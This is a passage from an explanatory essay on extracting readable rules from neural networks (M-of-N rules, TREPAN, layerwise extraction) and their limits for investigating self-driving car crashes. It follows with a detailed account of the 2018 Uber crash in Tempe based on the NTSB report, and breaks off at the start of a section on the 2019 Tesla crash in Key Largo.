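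Smolensky also explained why people want rules in words. Many people can read them, different readers can check whether a conclusion follows from them, and a beginner can apply them without experience. He gave the laws of a nation as an example. An expert's intuition and a network's weights lack these advantages. A court therefore needs the car's behaviour explained by rules in words, but if Smolensky was right, such rules can only be roughly correct.

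In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a critique from the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought needs symbols. Anyone who can think that a car is following a cyclist can also think that a cyclist is following a car. They explained this by proposing that the mind builds thoughts out of reusable parts, as people build sentences out of words. In a symbolic machine, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", so the machine can derive one from the other by its form. In a network, one node may stand for "A and B" and another for "A", but neither is part of the other, and activity in one simply causes activity in the other.

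They also pointed out that the label a researcher writes beside a node doesn't affect how the network runs. If she changes "pedestrian" to "lamp post", the car brakes exactly as before. This is a problem for rule extraction because any rule about hidden units depends on labels a person added. If she chooses the wrong label, the rule will be wrong, but she won't see any change in the car's behaviour.

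Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might implement a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program, in which case an exact set of rules would exist. Smolensky denied that this was true of intuition, and admitted that if it were, his central hypothesis would be wrong. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that researchers had already made many attempts to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

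The quarrel was about minds, and no experiment on a driving network will settle it. But researchers can measure how closely a set of rules approximates a particular network, and whether the approximation is good in the cases that matter.

### Reading rules off the weights

One approach is to describe each unit in the network with a rule. It assumes that every unit is either on or off, with an activation close to 1 or 0. A program searches for sets of inputs whose weights add up to more than the unit's threshold, whether the other inputs are on or off. Each set becomes an "and" rule, such as "if A and B and C are on, the unit fires."

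Translating even one unit can take too many rules. Suppose a unit has five inputs of equal weight and fires when any three are on. There are ten ways to choose three inputs from five, so the unit needs ten rules. A unit with twenty such inputs that fires when any ten are on needs 184,756 rules.

No other choice of "and" rules would reduce this number. When exactly ten inputs are on, some rule has to apply, and that rule has to mention all ten. If it left one out, it would also apply when only the other nine were on, and the unit does not fire then. Every group of ten therefore needs its own rule. Reading the rules for this single unit at one per second, without a break, would take more than two days.

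Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, avoided the explosion in the number of rules by using M-of-N rules, which have the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". One such rule replaces all 184,756 rules. The description of the three-unit braking network, "Brake when at least two of the three units are high", is also an M-of-N rule.

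Their method does not start from an ordinary network. They first take rules that experts have written, however imperfect, and build a network with a unit for each concept in them. They then train the network on examples, which corrects the rules but turns them into weights. To get rules back out, they go through six steps:

1. Group each unit's incoming connections by similar weight.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
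3. Delete any group that makes no difference to whether the unit fires.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of its conditions with the threshold.
6. Simplify the result into plain M-of-N rules where possible.

In one of their examples, a unit has seven inputs. After averaging, four have a weight of 1.1 and three have a weight of 6.1. If the threshold is 11, all four small inputs plus one large input reach only 10.5, while two large inputs alone reach 12.2. The small inputs never change the result, so the rule is "at least two of the three large inputs".

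Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene, and the other was to find the points at which a cell cuts out superfluous DNA. The M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network for 99% of the promoter examples and 93% of the others. For promoters, Towell and Shavlik extracted nine rules from a network with about 3,000 connections, and considered these rules "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than the network. Plain "and" rules matched the network on only 86% or 87% of examples, with more than 300 rules for each problem.

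Where the network was wrong, the M-of-N rules reproduced its answer much less often, only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for the other problem. These figures are for training examples, on which the networks probably made few mistakes, so they may rest on a small number of cases. But they are worrying for anyone who wants to use extracted rules after a crash. Suppose a car fails to brake when it should in 100 of 10,000 recorded scenes, and the rules match it in the other 9,900 scenes but in only 10 of the failures. Their overall fidelity is 99.1%, even though they miss 90 of the 100 failures.

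Towell and Shavlik offered a likely explanation for why their rules were sometimes more accurate than the network itself. Averaging the weights and deleting the weak groups removes many small influences that the network picked up by fitting its training examples too closely. In some artificial puzzles, the rules were entirely correct when the network was not. This helps a biologist who wants to learn about DNA, but it is a problem for an investigator, because the small influences that the method removes may have caused the crash. The rules from step 5 exactly describe the network that the earlier steps altered, not the original network.

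### When the weights are unequal

M-of-N rules are short only if the weights fall into a few groups, with nearly equal weights within each group. In an invented example, five detectors feed a brake unit, which fires when the weights of the active detectors add up to 5 or more.

| Detector | Weight |
|---|---|
| Person-shaped | 3 |
| Moving | 2 |
| Close | 2 |
| In the lane | 1 |
| Warm | 1 |

If the weights are treated as equal, each becomes 1.8, and the car brakes when at least three of the five detectors are active. This rule matches the unit for 28 of the 32 possible combinations, a fidelity of 87.5%, but two of the four errors involve people. The unit fires when only the "person-shaped" and "moving" detectors are active, and when only the "person-shaped" and "close" detectors are active. Under the rule, the car would not brake in either case.

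An exact description of the unit needs three rules. The unit fires if (1) "person-shaped" is active together with "moving" or "close", (2) "person-shaped", "in the lane" and "warm" are all active, or (3) "moving" and "close" are active together with "in the lane" or "warm". Three rules are readable, but a unit with hundreds of inputs, all with different weights, may need far more. Towell and Shavlik's program does not simplify a rule if this would produce more than five new ones, and keeps the weighted formula instead.

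### The network as an oracle

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik describe TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate a network without using the network's weights. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final result. TREPAN runs the network on many inputs, records the outputs, and builds a tree that imitates them.

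TREPAN first runs the network on its training examples, then looks for the question that best separates the different outputs. This may be an M-of-N question, such as "are at least two of these three symptoms present?" Each question divides the examples, so the lower branches of a tree grown directly from data soon have too few. TREPAN therefore makes up new inputs that fit all the earlier answers on a branch and runs the network on those too. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. It stopped extending a branch when nearly all inputs there gave the same output, and it stopped growing the tree at 15 questions.

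To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN calculates

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those for which the tree already matches the network. This is a sensible way to raise the average, but it neglects rare situations. Suppose 20% of inputs show a car ahead in daylight, and the tree matches the network for 90% of them. The priority of that branch is 0.02. If 0.1% of inputs show a child on a scooter at night, and the tree matches only half, the priority is 0.0005, forty times lower. With a limit of 15 questions, the tree may never reach the scooter.

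Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks and measured the results on examples that it had not used to build the tree.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Questions in the tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

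TREPAN's trees were up to three percentage points less accurate than the networks, but more accurate than trees grown directly from the data by a standard program. For heart disease, the standard program's tree was only 71.0% accurate. Its tree for protein-coding DNA used 155 questions, compared with ten in TREPAN's. TREPAN works with any kind of network because it needs only the network's inputs and outputs.

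### Fidelity, accuracy and brevity

People who extract rules want them to match the network, to be correct about the world, and to be short, but these aims conflict. The heart-disease network was right in 84.5% of cases, and a perfect set of medical rules would match it only in those cases. A doctor would prefer the perfect rules, but someone who wants to know why the network misdiagnosed a patient needs rules that make the same mistake.

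A rule can also have high fidelity and still be wrong in every dangerous case. If a car brakes hard in one out of 1,000 recorded moments, the rule "never brake hard" has a fidelity of 99.9%. Anyone who reports overall fidelity should therefore also report the fidelity for dangerous cases separately.

There is also no known method that reliably finds the shortest exact rules quickly. A network of threshold units can compute any combination of "and", "or" and "not", so someone can build one that fires only if its inputs meet a given list of logical conditions. If no input can meet them all, the shortest description of the network is "it never fires". A method that always found the shortest description would therefore also show whether any such list can be met. Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem. They have no method that solves it quickly in every case, and most believe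 none exists.

The same argument applies to checking an existing rule. To confirm that a network never fires, one has to rule out every possible combination of inputs, and 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Craven and Shavlik ran into this difficulty in practice and restricted the tests that TREPAN can use on a branch, because it might otherwise have to solve hard satisfiability problems to generate a suitable input.

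These results describe the worst case, and many real networks may be easier to translate. Researchers can also settle for fairly short rules that are nearly right, as TREPAN does. But then no one can be certain that the rules match the network on an untested input, and crashes often involve such inputs.

### Where the names come from

Both methods need names for the things in their rules. Towell and Shavlik took the names from the experts' original rules and assumed that training does not change what a unit stands for. They found that this was usually true in their networks but warned that a unit's meaning can shift greatly, especially when the original rules lack a concept that the network needs. Most networks, including those that drive cars, do not start from experts' rules.

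TREPAN doesn't need names for hidden units because its questions are about the network's inputs, but those inputs must mean something to people, as a patient's blood pressure does to a doctor. The inputs of a driving network are the brightness values of points in camera images, and a question such as "is point 40,312 darker than 0.3?" means nothing to a person. TREPAN also generates example inputs by choosing each value separately from the range found in the training data. With medical records, this may combine one patient's age with another's blood pressure. With camera images, it would produce random speckle, and a network's response to speckle reveals little about its response to a street.

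Hidden units are hard to use as a vocabulary for the rules. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, a survey of 132 extraction methods, note that in a distributed representation each number is nearly meaningless on its own.

Bader and colleagues pointed out that every extraction technique they knew of in 2004 had another limit. The techniques produced only propositional rules, which combine fixed statements, such as "If there is a cyclist in the left lane and the car is turning left, brake." A traffic law such as "Give way to any vehicle that is already on the roundabout" is more general. It applies to any number of vehicles, so expressing it in logic requires variables that can stand for any of them. A propositional version needs a separate rule for each vehicle and position.

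### A test on the layers of image networks

Experiments can test whether hidden layers resist translation into rules. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) analyzed image networks layer by layer and searched for the best M-of-N rule for each unit.

The researchers began with three small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each had two layers that detect local patterns in the image, a third layer of 128 units, and a final layer that picks the digit. The networks differed only in their activation function or training. For each unit, a program predicted whether its value was high or low from the units directly below it, and checked the prediction on 5,000 test images. The program always took the lower units' values from the network itself, so that errors in the rules for one layer would not spread to the next.

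The program chose the rule R with the smallest loss

L(R) = E(R) + β·C(R)

where E is the share of images for which the rule is wrong about the unit, C is the rule's complexity and β sets the penalty for complexity. To find C, the program counts the conditions in the rule as if someone had written it out in plain "and" rules, takes the logarithm, and scales the result so that the most complex possible rule scores 1. The 10-of-20 rule, with its 184,756 "and" rules of ten conditions each, scores exactly 1.

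The final layer gave the best results. Odense and d'Avila Garcez confirmed these results on two more networks, which they trained on photographs of faces and pictures of clothing.

| Images | Complexity without penalty | Match with the network | Complexity with penalty (β = 0.1) | Match with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Digits | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
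| Clothing | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

For the digits, giving up less than one percentage point of fidelity made the rules short enough to read. For a unit with 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.7 corresponds to about 10²⁷ conditions, while 0.06 corresponds to roughly 220. Some rules needed only 3 of the 128 units.

The hidden layers were harder to describe with rules. In the second layer, rules of medium complexity were wrong about 6% or 7% of the time in two of the networks. The third layer was the hardest to describe in the two networks that had learned in the ordinary way, and rules of every length left some error. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many inputs in this layer are each too weak to be included in a rule but have a large effect together. They admit that their program did not search every possible rule and that a better search might find better rules. They tentatively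 conclude that extracting rules from hidden layers is impractical and may be impossible.

The researchers also found no accurate rules of any length for the final layer of the third network. They had trained this network's lower layers to compress images before adding the final layer. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists this type of network among the successes.

Errors also accumulate when someone joins the rules for different layers. If the rules for three hidden units are each wrong 6% of the time, independently, at least one is wrong in about 17% of cases. The networks in this experiment were tiny compared with those in a car, where a chain of rules from the camera to the brake would pass through many layers.

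Rules for the final layer still give a clear account of the network's last step. An investigator might learn that a car brakes when at least two of units 14, 60 and 101 are high, and that only unit 60 was high before the crash. This would narrow her search, but she would still have to find out what those units detect and why units 14 and 101 stayed low. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest combining rules for the final layer with methods that show which parts of the image affect each unit.

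They also tried the rules on 1,000 images that they had altered slightly to fool the network. The network got every one wrong, but the rules got 376 right. The researchers saw this as a possible defence against such attacks. It is also another case in which rules do not reproduce a network's mistakes, since the rules and the network gave different answers for at least 376 images.

### Extraction in 2026

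Researchers are still publishing extraction methods. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) translates networks into answer set programming, a language for logical rules. Five networks with 32 to 128 hidden nodes were right in 95.1% to 96.3% of cases, and the rules extracted from them were right in 92.6% to 94%. The rules were between one and three percentage points less accurate than the networks, about the same loss as TREPAN's in the 1990s, though the tasks differ.

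*NeuroRule* (2026) describes a program that evolves sets of rules by variation and selection, keeping those that are short and imitate the network well. Rules trained on the network's outputs could perform better than rules trained on the original data. Some may also perform better than the network, especially on inputs unlike the training data. The paper concludes that black-box systems can be made explainable. But rules that perform better than the network on unfamiliar inputs must give different outputs for some of them, and an investigator most needs the rules to match the network on those inputs.

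According to *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), any method that approximates a network after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". It proposes building networks that people can read from the start. Each unit corresponds to a formula in Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can be partly true, for example to degree 0.7. If all the units still meet a certain condition after training, the network is the formula and there is no gap. If some do not, the formula is an approximation with a measurable error. This improves on checking a sample of inputs, but it cannot help with a car whose network has a different design. Someone would also still have to name the formula's basic statements, and if these are about points in an image, even an exact formula may be as hard to understand as the weights.

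### Behaviour without the computation

Even a tree with perfect fidelity may not show what a network responds to. For example, two driving networks might be tested only on streets where every pedestrian crosses at painted stripes. One brakes for the people and the other for the stripes. They behave identically in these tests, so TREPAN could extract the same tree, "if someone is on a crossing, brake", from both with 100% fidelity. The tree would accurately summarize what both cars did, but it would hide the fact that one of them will not brake for a person who crosses where there are no stripes.

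Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, object to a range of methods that explain a decision by the inputs that influenced it. These methods show what the output is sensitive to but not how the network computes it. The objection also applies to TREPAN, which does not examine the network's internals.

Another approach is to work out the algorithm that the weights carry out. Researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal by changing the part and observing the effect. Some use sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations as features that are easier to name. Sawant and Krejčí connect this work with attempts to translate a network's representations into logical rules. If the features are right, researchers would have the names that rule extraction has always lacked.

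The objection applies less to M-of-N extraction, because the method starts from the network's actual weights. But it changes those weights during extraction, and it works best on networks that were originally built from rules.

### What an auditor needs

Some people who examine a network don't need to know its algorithm. An auditor deciding whether a company may run its cars at night wants to know what the cars do in a wide range of situations, just as a driving examiner assesses a candidate's driving without studying their brain. A short, faithful summary may be enough for this purpose, which makes the optimism in *NeuroRule* easier to share.

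Such summaries would probably work best in a modular driving system where a network plans the car's path from a list of labelled objects with their positions and speeds. These inputs already have names, as they did in the heart-disease data, so TREPAN could produce a tree that an engineer can read. If no branch of the tree slowed the car for an animal, she could check by running the network itself in a simulation with a deer, and would lose only an afternoon if the tree was wrong.

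The opposite error is more dangerous. If the tree slows the car for animals but the network does not, the auditor may see no reason to test the network with a deer. She therefore needs tests chosen without looking at the extracted rules, and separate fidelity figures for rare and dangerous situations. Likewise, someone has to think of testing the network on a street without the stripes from the earlier example, because the need for that test can't be seen in any tree that TREPAN extracts from the original streets.

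A summary of the network's usual behaviour is less useful after a crash, because the investigator is interested in one decision, and a rule that fits 95% of decisions may not fit that one. Even if the rule fits, the decision may have had a different cause. If the rule is that the car ignores cyclists without lights, she still has to replay the recording with a light added to check whether the missing light made the difference.

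Extracted rules also affect what the company can claim not to have known. If its engineers saw before the release that the car never slowed for animals in an extracted tree, and did not follow it up, they can hardly say that no one could have foreseen a collision with a deer. If they never tried to extract any rules, it matters whether they should have. For a small planner with named inputs, the method takes little work and is decades old, so it is hard to imagine a good excuse for not trying it. For a network that goes straight from camera images to a path, they could reply that no existing method would have produced useful rules, but they would then have to show that they looked for the same faults by testing.

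## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, where the car logged readable labels

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), she was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car's driving system was modular. Its parts passed labelled results to one another, and its computers saved the labels, so investigators could find out why the car had not braked without extracting rules from a network.

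The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and software. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Press coverage from 2018 gives slightly different times because it relied on the board's preliminary report.

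### How a label became a predicted path

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement, describes how the software worked. One part combined data from a laser scanner, radars and cameras to detect objects, and labeled each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The label usually came with a goal, which for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to drive along that lane. The software also recorded where the sensors had already found the object, and used this tracking history and the goal to predict where the object would go next. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the planner slowed the car or steered it away.

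When an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict their path from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

One photograph of a woman in the road may not show which way she is walking, but two taken a second apart do. Each time the software changed its label, it lost the history and had only the equivalent of the latest photograph.

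### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, since the new label has no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
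| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the planner prepares to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around it; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
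| 0.02 | | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The label "pedestrian" never appears in the log. "Bicycle" was nearly right, since Herzberg had one with her, but the system assigned a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of traveling along that lane, and she was walking across it. The car slowed a little from about 44 mph before the emergency, but only because it was approaching a right turn on its route.

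Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or by increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it added this pause because false alarms would have made the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert her when it began. After the pause, the car would brake up to those limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually, even if braking harder would have made the crash less severe.

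### Room to stop

At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs a distance of

v² / 2a = 19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

to stop, if the brakes reach full force at once. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was roughly 110 metres away, nearly four times that distance.

Uber's limit on how fast braking could increase makes the margin smaller. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, which raises the stopping distance to about 41 metres. The car was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted then that Herzberg would walk into the car's lane, the car would have had just enough room to stop within Uber's braking limits.

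The car was only about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact, and the software correctly calculated that it could no longer prevent the collision within its limits. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would still have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to less than 20. Removing only the one-second pause, which has drawn much of the criticism, would have helped her only a little, because the software also limited how fast braking could increase and the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

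The Volvo also had a factory-built emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever the software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with this system on, using slightly different walking speeds and angles. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 simulations, because it slowed enough for her to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. But a British organisation, Thatcham Research, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

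### Traceable decisions and an unexplained classifier

The car didn't brake earlier because, until 1.2 seconds before impact, its software had predicted no path that required braking. This was partly because the object's label kept changing and the software discarded its past positions each time, and partly because the labels came with the wrong goals. At 1.2 seconds, the car didn't brake hard because Uber had programmed it to wait, and then not to brake hard for a collision it couldn't prevent. Both explanations lead to rules that people at Uber chose. A juror who knows nothing about software can see why it is a mistake to discard an object's past positions when its label changes.

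The labels divide one long calculation, from the sensors to the brakes, into steps, so an investigator can find the step that went wrong. An end-to-end system might have no intermediate result such as "other, stationary."

The labels don't fully explain even the written part of the software. It kept the label "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough to build up some history, but still predicted that the bicycle would move along the left lane, so lost history can't be the whole reason for that mistake. The NTSB notes that path prediction depended on many more factors than its table shows. Its investigators also needed Uber's cooperation to make use of the log. The company supplied the data, the playback and much of the description of the software, and an Uber manager was a member of the technical group that examined it.

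The investigation also did not explain why the classifier never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to the missing crosswalk and to a design that did not consider jaywalkers. But elsewhere it writes that the software could identify pedestrians and only failed to assign them jaywalking as a goal, which would explain the wrong predicted path but not the wrong label. Its only other comment is that identifying objects is "a challenging task for any ADS" (automated driving system). Perhaps the bicycle changed her outline, or her dark coat reflected too little light. The classifier was presumably a trained network, but the NTSB describes its outputs and not how it produced them.

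Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. This version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and predicted that she would cross. It would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The result suggests that better software could have saved her, but Uber had changed many things at once, so the test doesn't show why the old classifier failed.

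### Repairs to the rules

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018. By then its engineers had rewritten most of the rules that mattered in Tempe. The software now kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. The engineers also raised the limit on how fast braking could increase from 5 to 20 m/s³.

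Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on as well. Before the crash, both companies had considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority.

Engineers could make these changes without understanding the classifier's weights. An engineer who reads the rule "discard the history when the label changes" can delete it and know roughly what will happen.

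### Foreseeing that the classifier would fail

Although the labels were unexplained, the NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk of its system misidentifying objects. It argued that every system in development will make some mistakes of this kind, so Uber should have expected them and added other protection.

There is good evidence that Uber could have foreseen this kind of failure. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The company trained operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. Yet its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

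Uber's crash record gave less warning. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, its cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of these, and no Uber car hit a pedestrian. The operators' experience showed that people would walk into the road, and anyone who knew the design could work out that the software might not expect them to. But a manager who looked only at the crash record might have thought the system fairly safe.

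Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". Matthias would have required Uber to foresee the particular failure, but the company could have kept the Volvo's brakes switched on without knowing exactly when the classifier would go wrong.

### The investigation and the prosecutions

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively, and doing too little to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to the company's poor safety culture. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors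 the state's weak oversight of automated-vehicle testing and the decision by Herzberg, whose blood tested positive for methamphetamine, to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired.

The NTSB's finding of probable cause doesn't assign fault, and federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the agency's reports as evidence. Herzberg's family didn't need a trial because Uber settled with them soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

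The local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber, so the case went to Sheila Polk, the attorney of another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons and did not discuss the managers who decided how to staff the cars or the engineers who chose the braking rules. She wrote the letter eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. Polk returned the case to the local prosecutor and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

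In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. She faced up to eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, so no jury compared her conduct with Uber's. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the conviction to a misdemeanor if she completed probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

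### Vasquez's attention

An inward-facing camera recorded Vasquez throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. On an earlier lap, she had kept her eyes down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She last looked down six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up about one second before the impact.

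The purpose of these glances is less certain. Records from a streaming service show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show during the whole trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet operators used to report problems, but its log recorded no activity at the time. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was reading messages in a company program on her work phone. If they were right, her job was part of the reason she wasn't watching the road.

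The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would probably have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to brake. This estimate may be too low, because the NTSB assumed that the driver had to brake about two seconds before impact, when the car was still about 40 metres away. At the full braking force that police measured on that road, the car could have stopped in about 21 metres. The dashcam video shows Herzberg for only about two seconds, but investigators who visited the road at night found that people could see much further than the video suggests.

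### Did she take the blame for Uber's design?

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) opens with the Tempe crash. A crumple zone is the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system by taking the blame for a failure that the operator had limited control over. One of her main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators acted on false information because the control room had no direct gauge for a water level they needed to know.

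The comparison with Three Mile Island fits Vasquez only partly. Her car also failed to inform her, since it tracked an object for more than five seconds before it made a sound. But unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she could have seen the danger by looking through the windscreen, and could have taken control at any moment by touching the brake. Uber had trained her to watch for jaywalkers and forbidden her to use a phone. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". She therefore met the two usual conditions for responsibility, having control and knowing enough.

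However, the NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Wired reports that Google tried something similar with its own employees in 2013 and ended the experiment within weeks because they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep.

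Uber had made the operator's job harder. Until autumn 2017, two people sat in each car, one to watch the road and one to record problems. The company then gave both tasks to a single operator, which allowed it to run more cars. Some employees heard that Uber wanted more miles for its money, though it told Wired that cost was not a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said his colleagues were "very uneasy" about the change.

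Uber also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators doing so and dismissed nine of them. It probably missed others, because managers seldom checked the videos unless someone had reported a problem. Vasquez's supervisor had never reviewed hers. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put a second operator back in every car.

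The objection is right about Uber but does not clear Vasquez. She answered in court for looking away, which was her own doing, and not for the braking rules. Uber had to expect that some operator would eventually look away too, and her lapse might well have been harmless if the Volvo's automatic braking had been switched on or a colleague had been in the next seat. Her lawyer told the judge that with only one person in the car, it was "not a question of if but when". That makes Uber more to blame, but it hardly excuses her for watching television when she should have been watching the road. Still, it seems unfair that only she faced a criminal charge.

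After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again, limited its tests to 25 mph, and installed a camera that sounded a chime whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber could have taken these measures before the crash, though they would have made testing slower and more expensive. In MIT Technology Review, Elish argues that regulators should look at the whole arrangement of people and machines, not only at "algorithmic black boxes", and ask, for example, whether a person can reasonably do a safety driver's job. In Tempe, Uber could have asked that question first, and it was easier to answer than why the classifier failed.

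Prosecutors also charged the supervising human after a crash in a Los Angeles suburb in December 2019. Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when his car left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light and killed two people. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation, according to TRT World's *While Tesla driver's case ends, autopilot's ethical questions persist*. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith said that people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, but that Tesla's engineers arguably should know that drivers will trust such systems too much. A criminal court that tries only the driver cannot assign the manufacturer a share of the fault, but a civil jury can, and one did after another Tesla crash that year in Key Largo.

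## The 2019 Tesla crash in Key Largo, where a jury divided the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries. In August 2025, a federal jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, although the two sides had never agreed on why the car did not brake.

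McGee was using Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road and stopping.

### The last minute on Card Sound Road

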